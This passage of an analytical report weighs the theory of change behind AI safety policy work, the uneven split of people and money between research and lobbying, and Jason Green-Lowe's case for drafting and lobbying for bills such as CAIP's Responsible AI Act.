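# How AI safety policy work is meant to reduce risk, and the evidence that it influences policy

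## What a theory of change is, and the steps between policy work and lower risk

AI safety policy work is the attempt to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence through laws, regulations, public spending and agreements between states. Nonprofits, think tanks, university centres and some AI companies do it. The people involved broadly agree that the risks are serious, but they disagree about method. Some write bills and lobby for them now. Others want to understand how powerful AI will arrive before they recommend rules. Still others think neither approach will achieve much until the cause has voter support and money.

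A theory of change is a stated chain of testable steps that should lead from an activity to a result. The term comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In the UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance for British officials on evaluating policy, a theory of change also covers the assumptions behind each step, the strength of the evidence for them and the outside conditions they depend on. The guidance recommends writing down every reason why the steps might fail. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Theory of Change* gives "training leads to higher income" as an example of a bad one. It omits two steps, since trainees have to learn something and then use it at work before they earn more.

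In a 1995 paper, the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss argued for spelling out such steps. She thought complex programmes were hard to evaluate largely because the people running them were unclear about how early changes would produce later ones, according to Learning for Sustainability's *Using a theory of change (ToC) to better understand your program*. Steps that are written down can still be wrong. Weiss found many programme theories "simplistic, partial, or even downright wrong", according to *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a retrospective on that work. It gives the example of health campaigns that rest on the discredited idea that better knowledge changes attitudes and so behaviour. Some AI policy work similarly assumes that lawmakers will act on a good report once it is published.

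The result at the far end of the chain is usually a safer passage through transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky gave three more detailed descriptions, any one of which would do:

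- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, as of 2016.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition.

None of these requires a machine that resembles a human mind. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that people tend to take the phrase to mean something milder, like a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. "Transformative AI" refers to a change of that size. Its timing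 also matters, because a law can take several years to get from first draft to first enforcement, and it helps only if there is that much time before transformative AI arrives.

### The stages of policy work

Strategic analysis is research on how the transition to transformative AI may go and which interventions would help. It comes before work on any particular bill. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes much of this research as work on "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or feasible. They include how fast AI will advance, who will build the most capable systems, and when governments will be able to act. Someone who expects three or four American companies to build the most capable systems will want different laws from someone who expects hundreds of developers in many countries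 to build them. The review also notes that the field has more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals.

Policy design turns a goal into the outline of a rule. Suppose the analysis suggests that governments will hear too late about dangerous behaviour in new models. A designer might propose that developers report serious incidents, and might exempt small firms by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Drafters then have to decide what counts as an incident, how many days a company has to report it, which agency receives the report and what the penalty is. A careless definition can leave the rule applying to nothing.

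Advocacy is the work of getting the text adopted. This report uses "detailed legislative work" for drafting and advocacy together: writing bill text, finding sponsors, negotiating amendments and lobbying for passage.

US tax law affects which organizations can lobby. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can receive tax-deductible gifts but can do only a little lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) can lobby freely but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

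After a law passes, an agency has to implement it by hiring staff, writing detailed regulations and, in the example, building a channel for the reports. Enforcement means that someone notices when a company fails to report, and acts on it. Researchers also learn from these later steps. In a week of meetings with legislative staff, a researcher can learn that no agency is able to run a proposal they favour.

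### How a rule gets its force

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It goes to a committee, where most bills get no vote and go no further. If the committee takes it up, members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Passing the House takes a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate, and for most bills it takes 60 of the 100 votes to end it. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A bill still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced. Advocates therefore often try to attach a provision to a bill Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation act.

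State bills go through the same basic steps as federal ones but face fewer obstacles. Most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and one party often controls both chambers and the governor's office. But states also have obstacles of their own. California's appropriations committees can hold back a bill with significant costs and give little explanation. In New York, the governor often negotiates changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it, then signs it on the understanding that the legislature will enact those changes later.

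A statute, such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, binds the companies it covers until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A federal law or order can also override state statutes on the same subject, which is called preemption.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the executive branch. It can take effect the same day. But a president can use one to impose duties on private companies only where existing law grants that power, and a successor can revoke it without anyone else's approval. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI relied on a 1950 defence production law to make developers report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term, in January 2025.

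A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because a company can later withdraw its public promise. Regulators may sometimes treat a broken promise as consumer deception, but the pressure to keep it comes mostly from reputation and the threat of legislation. Voluntary commitments are much easier than statutes to obtain and to undo.

### The chain as a product

Put together, these stages give a rough formula for what a piece of legislative work is worth:

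**Expected reduction in risk = P(the work changes the bill) × P(the bill passes) × P(the state enforces the law and companies obey) × reduction in risk if they do**

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. Take a group that tries to get one safety clause into a bill, with numbers that are purely illustrative. It has a 5 percent chance of getting the clause in, the bill has a 30 percent chance of passing, there is a 50 percent chance of real enforcement and compliance, and the clause would then lower the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point:

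0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000075

That is 75 in a million, or about one chance in 13,000, of averting a catastrophe. Whether that is a lot depends on how large the catastrophe would be and how much the work costs.

The 5 percent has to measure counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group's work. If the sponsor would have added the clause anyway, the right figure is zero, no matter how many meetings the group held.

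The product can be no larger than its smallest factor. In the example, even if the group were certain to change the bill, the legislature were certain to pass it and enforcement were perfect, the result could not exceed 0.01, because the clause does no more than that. Perfect enforcement alone would only double the result, whereas raising the group's chance of changing the bill from 5 to 50 percent would multiply it by ten. Much of the disagreement over method is about which factors are small and which can be changed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* identifies persuasion as the weakest step. People who favour strategic analysis worry more about the last factor, the policy's effect on risk, which might be to raise it.

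If the clause raises risk by one percentage point, the answer becomes −0.000075, and every improvement in drafting, lobbying or enforcement makes matters worse. A law could raise risk by fixing a poor standard in place, or by using up the will to pass a better one. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warned that incremental legislation often satisfies politicians that they have dealt with a problem while it exhausts the advocates. Early victories can also rouse the opposition. But a law can also make a stronger later law easier to pass or enforce. If people value it mainly for that reason, it is a groundwork law, and the simple product leaves out most of its value.

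The factors also interact. Suppose the bill would lower risk by two percentage points without the clause and by three with it. If the clause provokes enough opposition to cut the bill's chance of passing from 30 percent to below 20 percent, the group does harm by getting it added, because the expected reduction in risk is the same at 20 percent (0.2 × 0.03 = 0.3 × 0.02) and smaller below that.

### Policy windows and salience

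A bill's chance of passing also changes over time, often abruptly. In the standard account, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have developed, and the political mood, including who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which a stalled bill can pass. Crises and elections open these windows. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught attention.

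*Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), written for health campaigners, gives an everyday example in which a news report on new diabetes figures puts a bill in the headlines and makes its passage possible. The bill's chances can fall just as quickly if its champion loses office.

Suppose a bill has a 2 percent chance of passing in an ordinary year and a 50 percent chance in a window year, and that one year in ten is a window. Window years then account for nearly three quarters of the bill's long-run chance of passing. A group can use a window if it already has finished text and a willing sponsor, but probably not if it starts drafting when the crisis breaks. This is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't determine how to divide that preparation between drafting the bill and analyzing what it should do.

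Salience, the weight voters give an issue compared with others, affects how often policy windows open. It is separate from which side voters favour. A large majority can tell pollsters they want stricter rules on AI, but if hardly any of them choose a candidate on that basis, a legislator who ignores them loses few votes.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Teles and Schmitt compared two American campaigns that looked similar on paper. Health reformers had decades of research, coalitions and grassroots money, and in 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Campaigners for a cap on carbon emissions had large budgets, business allies and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt wrote that the difference may have been mainly luck. In their view, no single organisation ever produces such a law, though many present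 themselves as decisive.

The counterfactual definition of influence is the right one, but it gives awkward answers when many groups push for the same policy. If five groups back a bill and any four would have been enough, each group's counterfactual influence is zero, although together they may have caused the bill to pass. If the bill needed all five, each group can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without it. Because funders reward success, groups are likely to make this second claim to them.

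Failures also go unnoticed. If twenty groups each back a different bill with a one in ten chance of passing whatever anyone does, about two bills will pass, and two groups can report a victory without having changed anything. INCLUDE, a research platform on development policy, notes that advocacy efforts build on earlier successes and discard failures, which also skews the record for evaluators. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview with both political scientists, Teles compared a polluter's position to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate supplies the bullet, but chance mostly determines when it fires, so people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

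*Advocacy Evaluation* cautions that the number of visits to policymakers may reveal little about whether any of them changed their minds. Evaluators also cannot run a controlled trial on a single statute. Teles and Schmitt concluded that judging advocacy is a craft, and that funders should assess whole organisations over long periods rather than particular campaigns.

Process tracing, a more structured alternative, tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence that each step would leave. If a group put the incident-reporting clause into a bill, its draft should predate the sponsor's, the wording should match, and the sponsor's staff should remember where the text came from. The investigator looks just as hard for evidence of rival explanations, such as an earlier bill with the same clause.

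Evidence supports a claim more strongly the likelier it is to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20 percent belief that the group was responsible. A record of meetings with the sponsor might turn up 95 percent of the time if it was and 80 percent of the time if it was not, since busy groups meet most sponsors anyway. Finding that record raises the belief only to about 23 percent. Distinctive wording from the group's private draft might turn up 60 percent of the time if the claim is true and 5 percent if it is false, so finding it raises the belief from 20 percent to 75. These figures are invented, but evaluators do reason this way, and the UK Government guidance describes the method as Bayesian updating. The guidance also warns that support for one causal story may not exclude others, and that such methods can't precisely estimate the size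 of an effect. Process tracing can therefore make it more or less credible that a group changed a bill, but the 0.05 at the start of the chain remains a matter of judgement.

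## How people and money divide between research, drafting and lobbying

Most people paid to work on AI governance in the United States do research, and far fewer try to get policies adopted. The usual evidence for this is a 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He had a stake in the result, because his group was running out of money and he thought funders were wrong to favour research.

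He used organisations' websites, and LinkedIn to some extent, to sort people into two groups by job title. One group had titles like "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst", and the other had titles like "government relations associate" and "communications director". He split managers according to what their staff did, and support staff according to the organisation's mix of work. He counted anyone who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI as half a person. The scheme has no category for drafting, so a policy analyst who only writes bill text counts as a researcher.

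Green-Lowe left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and people who work on recruitment, fundraising or conferences. He also left out the ten staff of his own group, because he expected them to need jobs in other fields soon. He excluded the 22 staff at Epoch AI too, which mostly tracks trends in AI capabilities. The ratio falls to 3.1 if all ten of his colleagues count as advocates, rises to 4.0 if Epoch's staff count as researchers, and is 3.4 with both changes.

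He never published the list, because some of the organisations on it prefer not to be known as AI safety groups and he worried that a quarrel over it would distract from his argument. He offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to see it, and pointed out that anyone could build a similar list in a few hours. But other people can't check how he sorted the organisations, and he called some of those decisions snap judgments.

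Researchers also brief officials, so some of their time counts as advocacy. Green-Lowe adjusts for this by assuming that 200 researchers each spend 10 percent of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as a full-time advocate. That adds the equivalent of 10 advocates (200 × 0.1 × 0.5) and removes the equivalent of 20 researchers, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. Both assumptions are guesses, and the ratio is sensitive to them. If researchers spent 30 percent of their time on advocacy and were as effective as full-time advocates, the ratio would be about 1.2 to one.

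*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a separate worldwide count, estimated that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. It lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff, and labels whole organisations rather than individuals. Organisations labelled "advocacy" employ 79 people and those labelled "research" employ 161. The biggest label, "governance", covers 223 people, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the staff of Encode AI, which lobbies for bills, and 50 officials at the European AI Office. Depending on how many of these 223 are advocates, advocates make up between 16% and 62% of the 489 staff.

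The individual entries are rough too. A reader who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Another reader thought the totals were much too low, because many people work on AI safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way. Some groups are also classified differently in the two counts. Green-Lowe gave Apollo Research, which tests AI models, as an example of a British governance research group, while the worldwide count lists it as technical.

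### Who drafts bills

Michael Dickens reached a similar conclusion about advocacy in a 2025 landscape review of 34 areas and 77 organisations for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, suggests that "implementation" work, such as drafting, advocacy and communication, receives less than 10 percent as much funding as research.

That figure is not very reliable. Dickens wrote that he had made no serious attempt to estimate how much went to each. His evidence on policy staff was Green-Lowe's count, so his review doesn't independently confirm that count. He had three months and no background in policy, and he looked closely at only two areas, advocacy on existential risk and the effects of AI on animals.

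His lists of who does what are more useful. He named seven groups in the US, UK and Australia that talk to policymakers about existential risk, some with no more than one full-time person doing so. He could name only three that write legislation: Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety with its lobbying arm, and the Center for AI Policy, which was already mostly defunct. Someone who had worked on such bills told him that few others wrote them. The list of three may be incomplete, since people who draft bills often don't publish them.

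So drafting looks like the smallest of the three stages, at least among nonprofits. But as far as Dickens could tell, legislators had written most of the AI safety bills he found, and Congress and many state legislatures employ lawyers to turn a member's idea into legal text. Those lawyers may not have a view on which AI systems a safety clause should cover.

### Where the grants go

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. That source gives no equivalent total for policy, so the split has to come from individual grants. The table uses *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025), an entry from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies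 much of Coefficient's money, and a grant list from around early 2025, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | Think-tank research |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million | University research |
| GovAI | $3.0 million | General support for a research centre |
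| Global Shield | $2.3 million | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks |
| Good Ancestors Policy | $0.6 million | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks |
| Training for Good | $0.5 million | Running costs and an EU tech policy fellowship |

The three research organisations received $19.9 million and the two advocacy groups $2.9 million, a ratio of about seven to one. These are only some of the larger policy grants, and the advocacy money covers other catastrophes as well as AI. Grant labels make a full count difficult. Searching the grant titles for "policy" would miss both Oxford and GovAI. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, the funder's governance and policy team recommended $10 million over three years for RAND, a research institute, in September 2025, but the money was for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

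Data on other funders don't make the division any clearer. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $34 million in 2025, 86 percent of it to AI. Tallinn wants to restrict AI through measures such as liability laws and speed limits, so some of that money presumably went to advocacy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks 13 funders but doesn't separate research from lobbying. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice.

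### What lobbyists spend

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), another 501(c)(4) that lobbies for AI safeguards, reported to the Senate that it spent $230,000 from July to September 2024 alone, a rate of $920,000 a year. This casts doubt on the claim, made by people who want more money for advocacy, that the Action Fund spent the most of any AI safety group of its type.

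On the other side, spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders. That is about 420 times the Action Fund's figure. If Americans for Responsible Innovation kept up its 2024 rate, the $130 million would be about 100 times the two groups' combined spending.

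These totals are inexact because a lobbying report gives one sum for the quarter and lists the issues without dividing the sum among them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, reported a single sum of $230,000 for three issue areas and two lobbyists. Companies like Microsoft also lobby on tax and procurement, so anyone using their totals has to decide how much to count as AI lobbying.

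The number of lobbyists has the same problem. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, 26 percent of the total, up from 1,311 (11 percent) in 2020. But that count includes lobbyists who spent any part of their time on AI, so it isn't comparable to Green-Lowe's 55.75 full-time equivalents.

Not all company money is spent opposing regulation. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported, from disclosures seen by CNBC, that the two companies together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026. Anthropic's share was $1.97 million, more than six times what the Action Fund spent in all of 2025. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, so its spending is hard to classify as for or against regulation.

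### How tax law favours research

Part of the imbalance comes from the tax code. Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research nonprofit, a 501(c)(3). Under rules that took effect in 2026, the first 0.5 percent of income given away earns no deduction, which here is $25,000. The other $975,000 is deductible, and for top earners the federal saving is at most 35 cents on the dollar:

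$975,000 × 0.35 = $341,250

The $1 million gift to the research group therefore costs the donor $658,750 after the tax deduction. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group are not deductible, so the same personal cost would give that group only $658,750. To prefer the lobbying group, the donor has to believe that a dollar does about one and a half times as much good there.

State taxes can widen the gap, and gifts of shares follow different rules. The gap can disappear for smaller gifts. For example, someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in total is exactly at the 0.5 percent floor, so they get no federal deduction either way.

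The effect on institutions is probably larger. Most donor-advised funds and corporate matching schemes pay only 501(c)(3)s, and private foundations face a tax on money they spend on lobbying. Even funders that can legally support a 501(c)(4) may not want a partisan reputation. Coefficient does fund 501(c)(4)s, and gave Americans for Responsible Innovation $3 million in 2024. Institutions can also be cautious about ordinary policy grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed friction within their institution over several kinds of grant, including "policy-adjacent work", according to Manifund.

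Still, the law lets charities lobby more than many of them do. A 501(c)(3) that opts into a spending test can use 20 percent of its first $500,000 in spending, and a declining share of the rest, for lobbying, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $6 million a year can spend $450,000 of it on lobbying, which is more than the Action Fund spent. Explaining a risk to a legislator without taking a position on particular legislation generally doesn't count as lobbying. Several of the groups that campaign hardest on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US, are 501(c)(3)s, so tax status is a poor guide to whether a group does research or advocacy.

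### Whether the balance shifted in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Green-Lowe's headcount in 2026, so the evidence of a shift is mostly about money. The biggest change is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is more than 250 times the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying budget. But the group is tied to three political action committees, and much of its work concerns elections, which doesn't increase the number of people taking amendments to legislative committees.

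Such money is also hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic, which gave $20 million, was the group's only publicly disclosed donor. Any estimate of total advocacy funding will miss gifts that neither the donor nor the recipient announces.

Big funders are also paying more attention to policy. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced a separate US AI policy team, which is hiring "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers. Watney previously helped run the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient credits with changing policy. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has paid for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. It also gave $301,600 to a group that coordinates about 130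 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity.

Research is also growing fast. GovAI took on 11 new research scholars, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to double a technical research team to more than 30 people and start a governance research group. If Coefficient commits $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, the increase over 2025 will be about $650 million, eight times the total Public First Action says it has raised. Advocacy's share has probably grown from a very low base, mostly through campaign money. There is no sign yet of a similar increase in the number of people who draft bills.

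### What a ratio cannot settle

Green-Lowe thought the ratio of researchers to advocates was plainly wrong and wanted most researchers to retrain as advocates. That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. A good paper on incident reporting can help advocates in fifty state capitals at once, while a lobbyist can attend only a limited number of meetings. The right ratio depends on how much one more person would add in each job, and it might be sensible to have three researchers per advocate or one researcher per ten advocates.

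Headcounts also miss some of the people doing the work. A safety group can hire an outside lobbying firm for a few months, and neither the firm's staff nor the group's volunteers will appear on the group's website. In a headcount, a former Senate chief of staff and a new graduate also count as the same amount of advocacy.

Hiring problems and unanswered policy questions would be better evidence of a shortage. If experienced lobbyists want to work on AI safety but can't find jobs, advocacy is short of money. If lobbying jobs stay empty for months, it is short of people. If legislative staff ask for a workable definition of a dangerous capability and nobody has one, the shortage is in research, however many researchers there are.

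## The case for drafting bills and lobbying for them now

The most detailed case for moving people into lobbying is *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post sequence Green-Lowe published in 2025 while the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was running out of money. He starts from the view that AI companies have bad incentives and that more research won't change those incentives.

A company that releases a powerful model early keeps the profits and the market share, but if the model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people. He compares this with cars before seat belts and flammable children's pyjamas, where safety was worth the money to society but manufacturers had too little reason to pay for it. Courts are only a partial remedy. A company can charge customers for using ChatGPT, but a bystander it harms has to sue for compensation, and most never do. A law that requires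 an audit, or makes the company pay for the harm, changes the company's incentives in a way that another paper about the danger does not.

Voluntary promises don't solve the problem either, because a single company that refuses or cheats could release something dangerous. Green-Lowe points to OpenAI's promise to use 20 percent of its computing power for safety research, which he says the company broke at no financial cost. He wanted to concentrate on Congress because it can overrule the largest companies and rarely repeals its laws. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Biden's order on AI. He thought states were too weak. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, more than the $20 million budget of the civil division at California's Department of Justice. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law after he wrote this, so he may have underrated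 what states would do.

The other half of the argument is that legislators and their staff have little time for AI. He estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it. Someone with half an hour can read a short bill and decide whether to support it, but can't compare six regulatory schemes and then write one. Filling in details also leaves staff less time to find cosponsors.

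He found that many offices lacked basic facts. In December 2024 he met at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is. These are one lobbyist's anecdotes, but they fit his claim that the shortage is of people to explain what researchers already know. They fit the case for finished bills less well, because an office that needs a data centre explained is far from ready to judge a licensing scheme.

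### What drafting teaches

People who draft a bill also discover questions they hadn't considered. When CAIP showed people its model bill, one of the most common questions was which cabinet department should house the proposed safety office. CAIP's staff had to study how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. They considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce and writes technical standards, but its employees said it didn't want to host any enforcement. The staff concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in a December 2024 bill.

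A literature review would probably have missed NIST's reluctance, since agencies seldom publish what they would rather not do. But NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, so a careful reader could have guessed it. Romney's bill suggests that CAIP had found a sensible answer, but also that a senator's office could reach the same answer on its own.

His argument implies that researchers should make specific proposals. "The government could require owners of advanced chips to register them" leaves nearly every detail undecided. He preferred a proposal for the Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff to collect annual reports on the location of every chip of two named models. Someone can then object that three is too few, or that Energy is the wrong department. A useful bill may be only three pages long, and he thought most researchers could learn to write one from a cheap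 textbook and existing bills, because Congress has its own lawyers to fix the formatting.

CAIP's own bill, the Responsible AI Act, was more ambitious. Green-Lowe and his colleagues published it in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, with more work for private auditors and less for officials. It had four main parts:

- **Audits.** Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pay for private audits. A small government office, with special powers to hire technical staff quickly, would check the audits and could block a release.
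- **Liability.** Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share responsibility for all of it, so a developer couldn't shift the blame to a partner with no money. Groups of people with at least $1 billion in tangible damages could sue.
- **Hardware.** The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
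- **Emergency powers.** The government could act at once if a system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

He put the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. Against that he set a deliberately cautious estimate of the benefit. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

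On those figures, the law would be worth its annual cost if it had about a one in a million chance of preventing the billion deaths. Almost anything would pass this test. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, which would be worth paying if it raised the chance of such a law by two in a million. A rival lobbying group or a research institute could claim as much, so the calculation doesn't help donors choose between them. It also assumes that the law would not raise the risk, and people who want more strategic analysis first are less sure of that.

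### Orphaned policies

He listed eleven good ideas, which he called "orphaned policies", that as far as he knew in mid-2025 nobody had developed into something a decision-maker could adopt. This suggests that a shortage of ideas is not the bottleneck.

One is the windfall clause, a commitment by AI companies to give away most of their profits if those profits become enormous. Researchers at GovAI proposed it in 2020, with rates that rise with profits, like tax brackets. Five years later, he could find no sample wording for a company's charter, and no sign that anyone had asked a company to adopt it.

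Another is an antitrust waiver. Competitors may worry that meeting to agree on minimum safety standards would break competition law, or may use that worry as an excuse not to meet. In 2021 the Institute for Law & AI proposed that the government promise not to prosecute companies for such meetings. Nobody had written the letter that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would sign to make that promise.

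The proposal for compulsory insurance is missing much more detail. CAIP's co-founder Thomas Larsen strongly favoured requiring insurance because an insurer that has to pay for disasters has a reason to charge careless developers more. But CAIP never settled how much cover a developer should have to buy, how large the deductible could be, which harms a policy could exclude, or who would pay if one huge claim bankrupted the insurer.

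The three gaps need different kinds of work. A lawyer could draft the waiver letter in a few days, and the windfall clause mostly needs a drafter and someone to keep pressing companies. Insurance needs research, because nobody can write the bill until someone has worked out the numbers. His proposal for monitoring chips also needs research, since he knew of several papers on possible hardware features but none with concrete estimates of cost and development time. The list supports his complaint that the field leaves ideas unfinished, but some of the unfinished work is for researchers, and it is more practical than what most of them do.

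### Having text ready for a crisis

Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the Responsible AI Act soon. He planned to make its proposals familiar, so that when something forced Congress to act, staff would know that a detailed bill existed and whom to call about it. A mass movement might force Congress to act, but he thought that was many years away. He thought a more likely trigger was a disaster caused by AI that shocked the country but left the government working.

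He gave three precedents: the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks, the Dodd-Frank financial reforms after the 2008 crash, and the huge welfare payments during the Covid pandemic. In each case Congress passed something that had looked impossible shortly before. He thought AI safety had already missed one policy window in spring 2023, when warnings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress and the movement had no bill to offer. CAIP started that June and took ten months to publish its first text, so a group that waits until Congress is alarmed before starting work can be many months late.

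The precedents also show that speed matters more in some crises than in others. The PATRIOT Act became law about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, which left little time to write anything new. Dodd-Frank took nearly two years, long enough for a competent group to start from nothing. None of the three precedents shows that Congress used text from a small outside group, which is the part of the plan that matters most for CAIP.

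Another weakness of the plan is that the group has to survive until a window opens. If each year has a one in ten chance of bringing a window, as in the earlier illustration, a group that lasts two years has only a 19 percent chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9²). The published bill outlasts the group, but the group's contacts fade as its lobbyists find other jobs and congressional staff move on. One reader of CAIP's appeal for money was reluctant to give unless others did too, because he thought a gift was worth far more if the group was going to last.

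### How many researchers an advocate needs

He argues that the value of research depends on how many advocates there are to use it. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site and advocates to builders. With 1,000 workers, it makes sense to have one full-time surveyor, because even a small improvement in the layout helps all the builders. With only two workers, both should build. By his count, the field had between three and four researchers for every advocate.

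He sorts jobs by how directly they affect a company's incentives. Legislators and regulators change those incentives themselves. Advocates are one step away because they persuade legislators, drafters are two steps away, people who comment on other people's proposals are three, and those who write general theory are at least four. His case is mainly for lobbying, since he would put 10 or 20 percent of the field on drafting and other direct support, such as polling, and most of the rest on advocacy.

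If his figure of 55.75 advocates is right, a researcher has to make each advocate about 1.8 percent more effective to do as much good as one extra advocate. Writing the first workable definition of a dangerous model might easily achieve that, though writing the 200th overview of AI risks probably won't.

A toy model shows how much depends on the value of research. Suppose that what the field achieves is

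**output = A^a × R^(1−a)**

where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much advocacy matters. A 1 percent increase in advocates raises output by about *a* percent. With a fixed number of people, the best split puts a share *a* of them into advocacy. The table uses the counted staff of 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers. The units of output change with *a*, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

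| Weight on advocacy (*a*) | Output with the counted split | Output with the best split | Advocates in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77 | 147 | 194 |
| 0.50 | 106 | 129 | 129 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 147 | 65 |

If *a* is 0.75, the field achieves about half of what it could, and 138 researchers should change jobs. If *a* is 0.25, the counted split is almost perfect, and only about nine researchers should change jobs. Nobody has measured *a*, and doing so would probably require comparing many similar campaigns.

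Despite this uncertainty, a modest shift towards advocacy is fairly easy to defend. In the model, one more advocate is worth more than one more researcher whenever *a* is above 0.22, the share of the staff who were already advocates. His stronger claim, that advocates should outnumber researchers, holds only if *a* is above 0.5.

The model also assumes that people are equally good at either job, though he thinks the best advocates are extroverts who like meeting strangers, a trait he finds uncommon among researchers. With *a* at 0.75, this assumption hardly matters at first, because a researcher would need to be only about a tenth as good at advocacy as the existing advocates to be worth moving. With *a* at 0.25, they would need to be more than 80 percent as good. But the model also treats research as if it expired each year. If old papers stay useful, as the list of orphaned policies implies,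 the field already has a stock of research to draw on and the case for switching is stronger.

### What happened to CAIP

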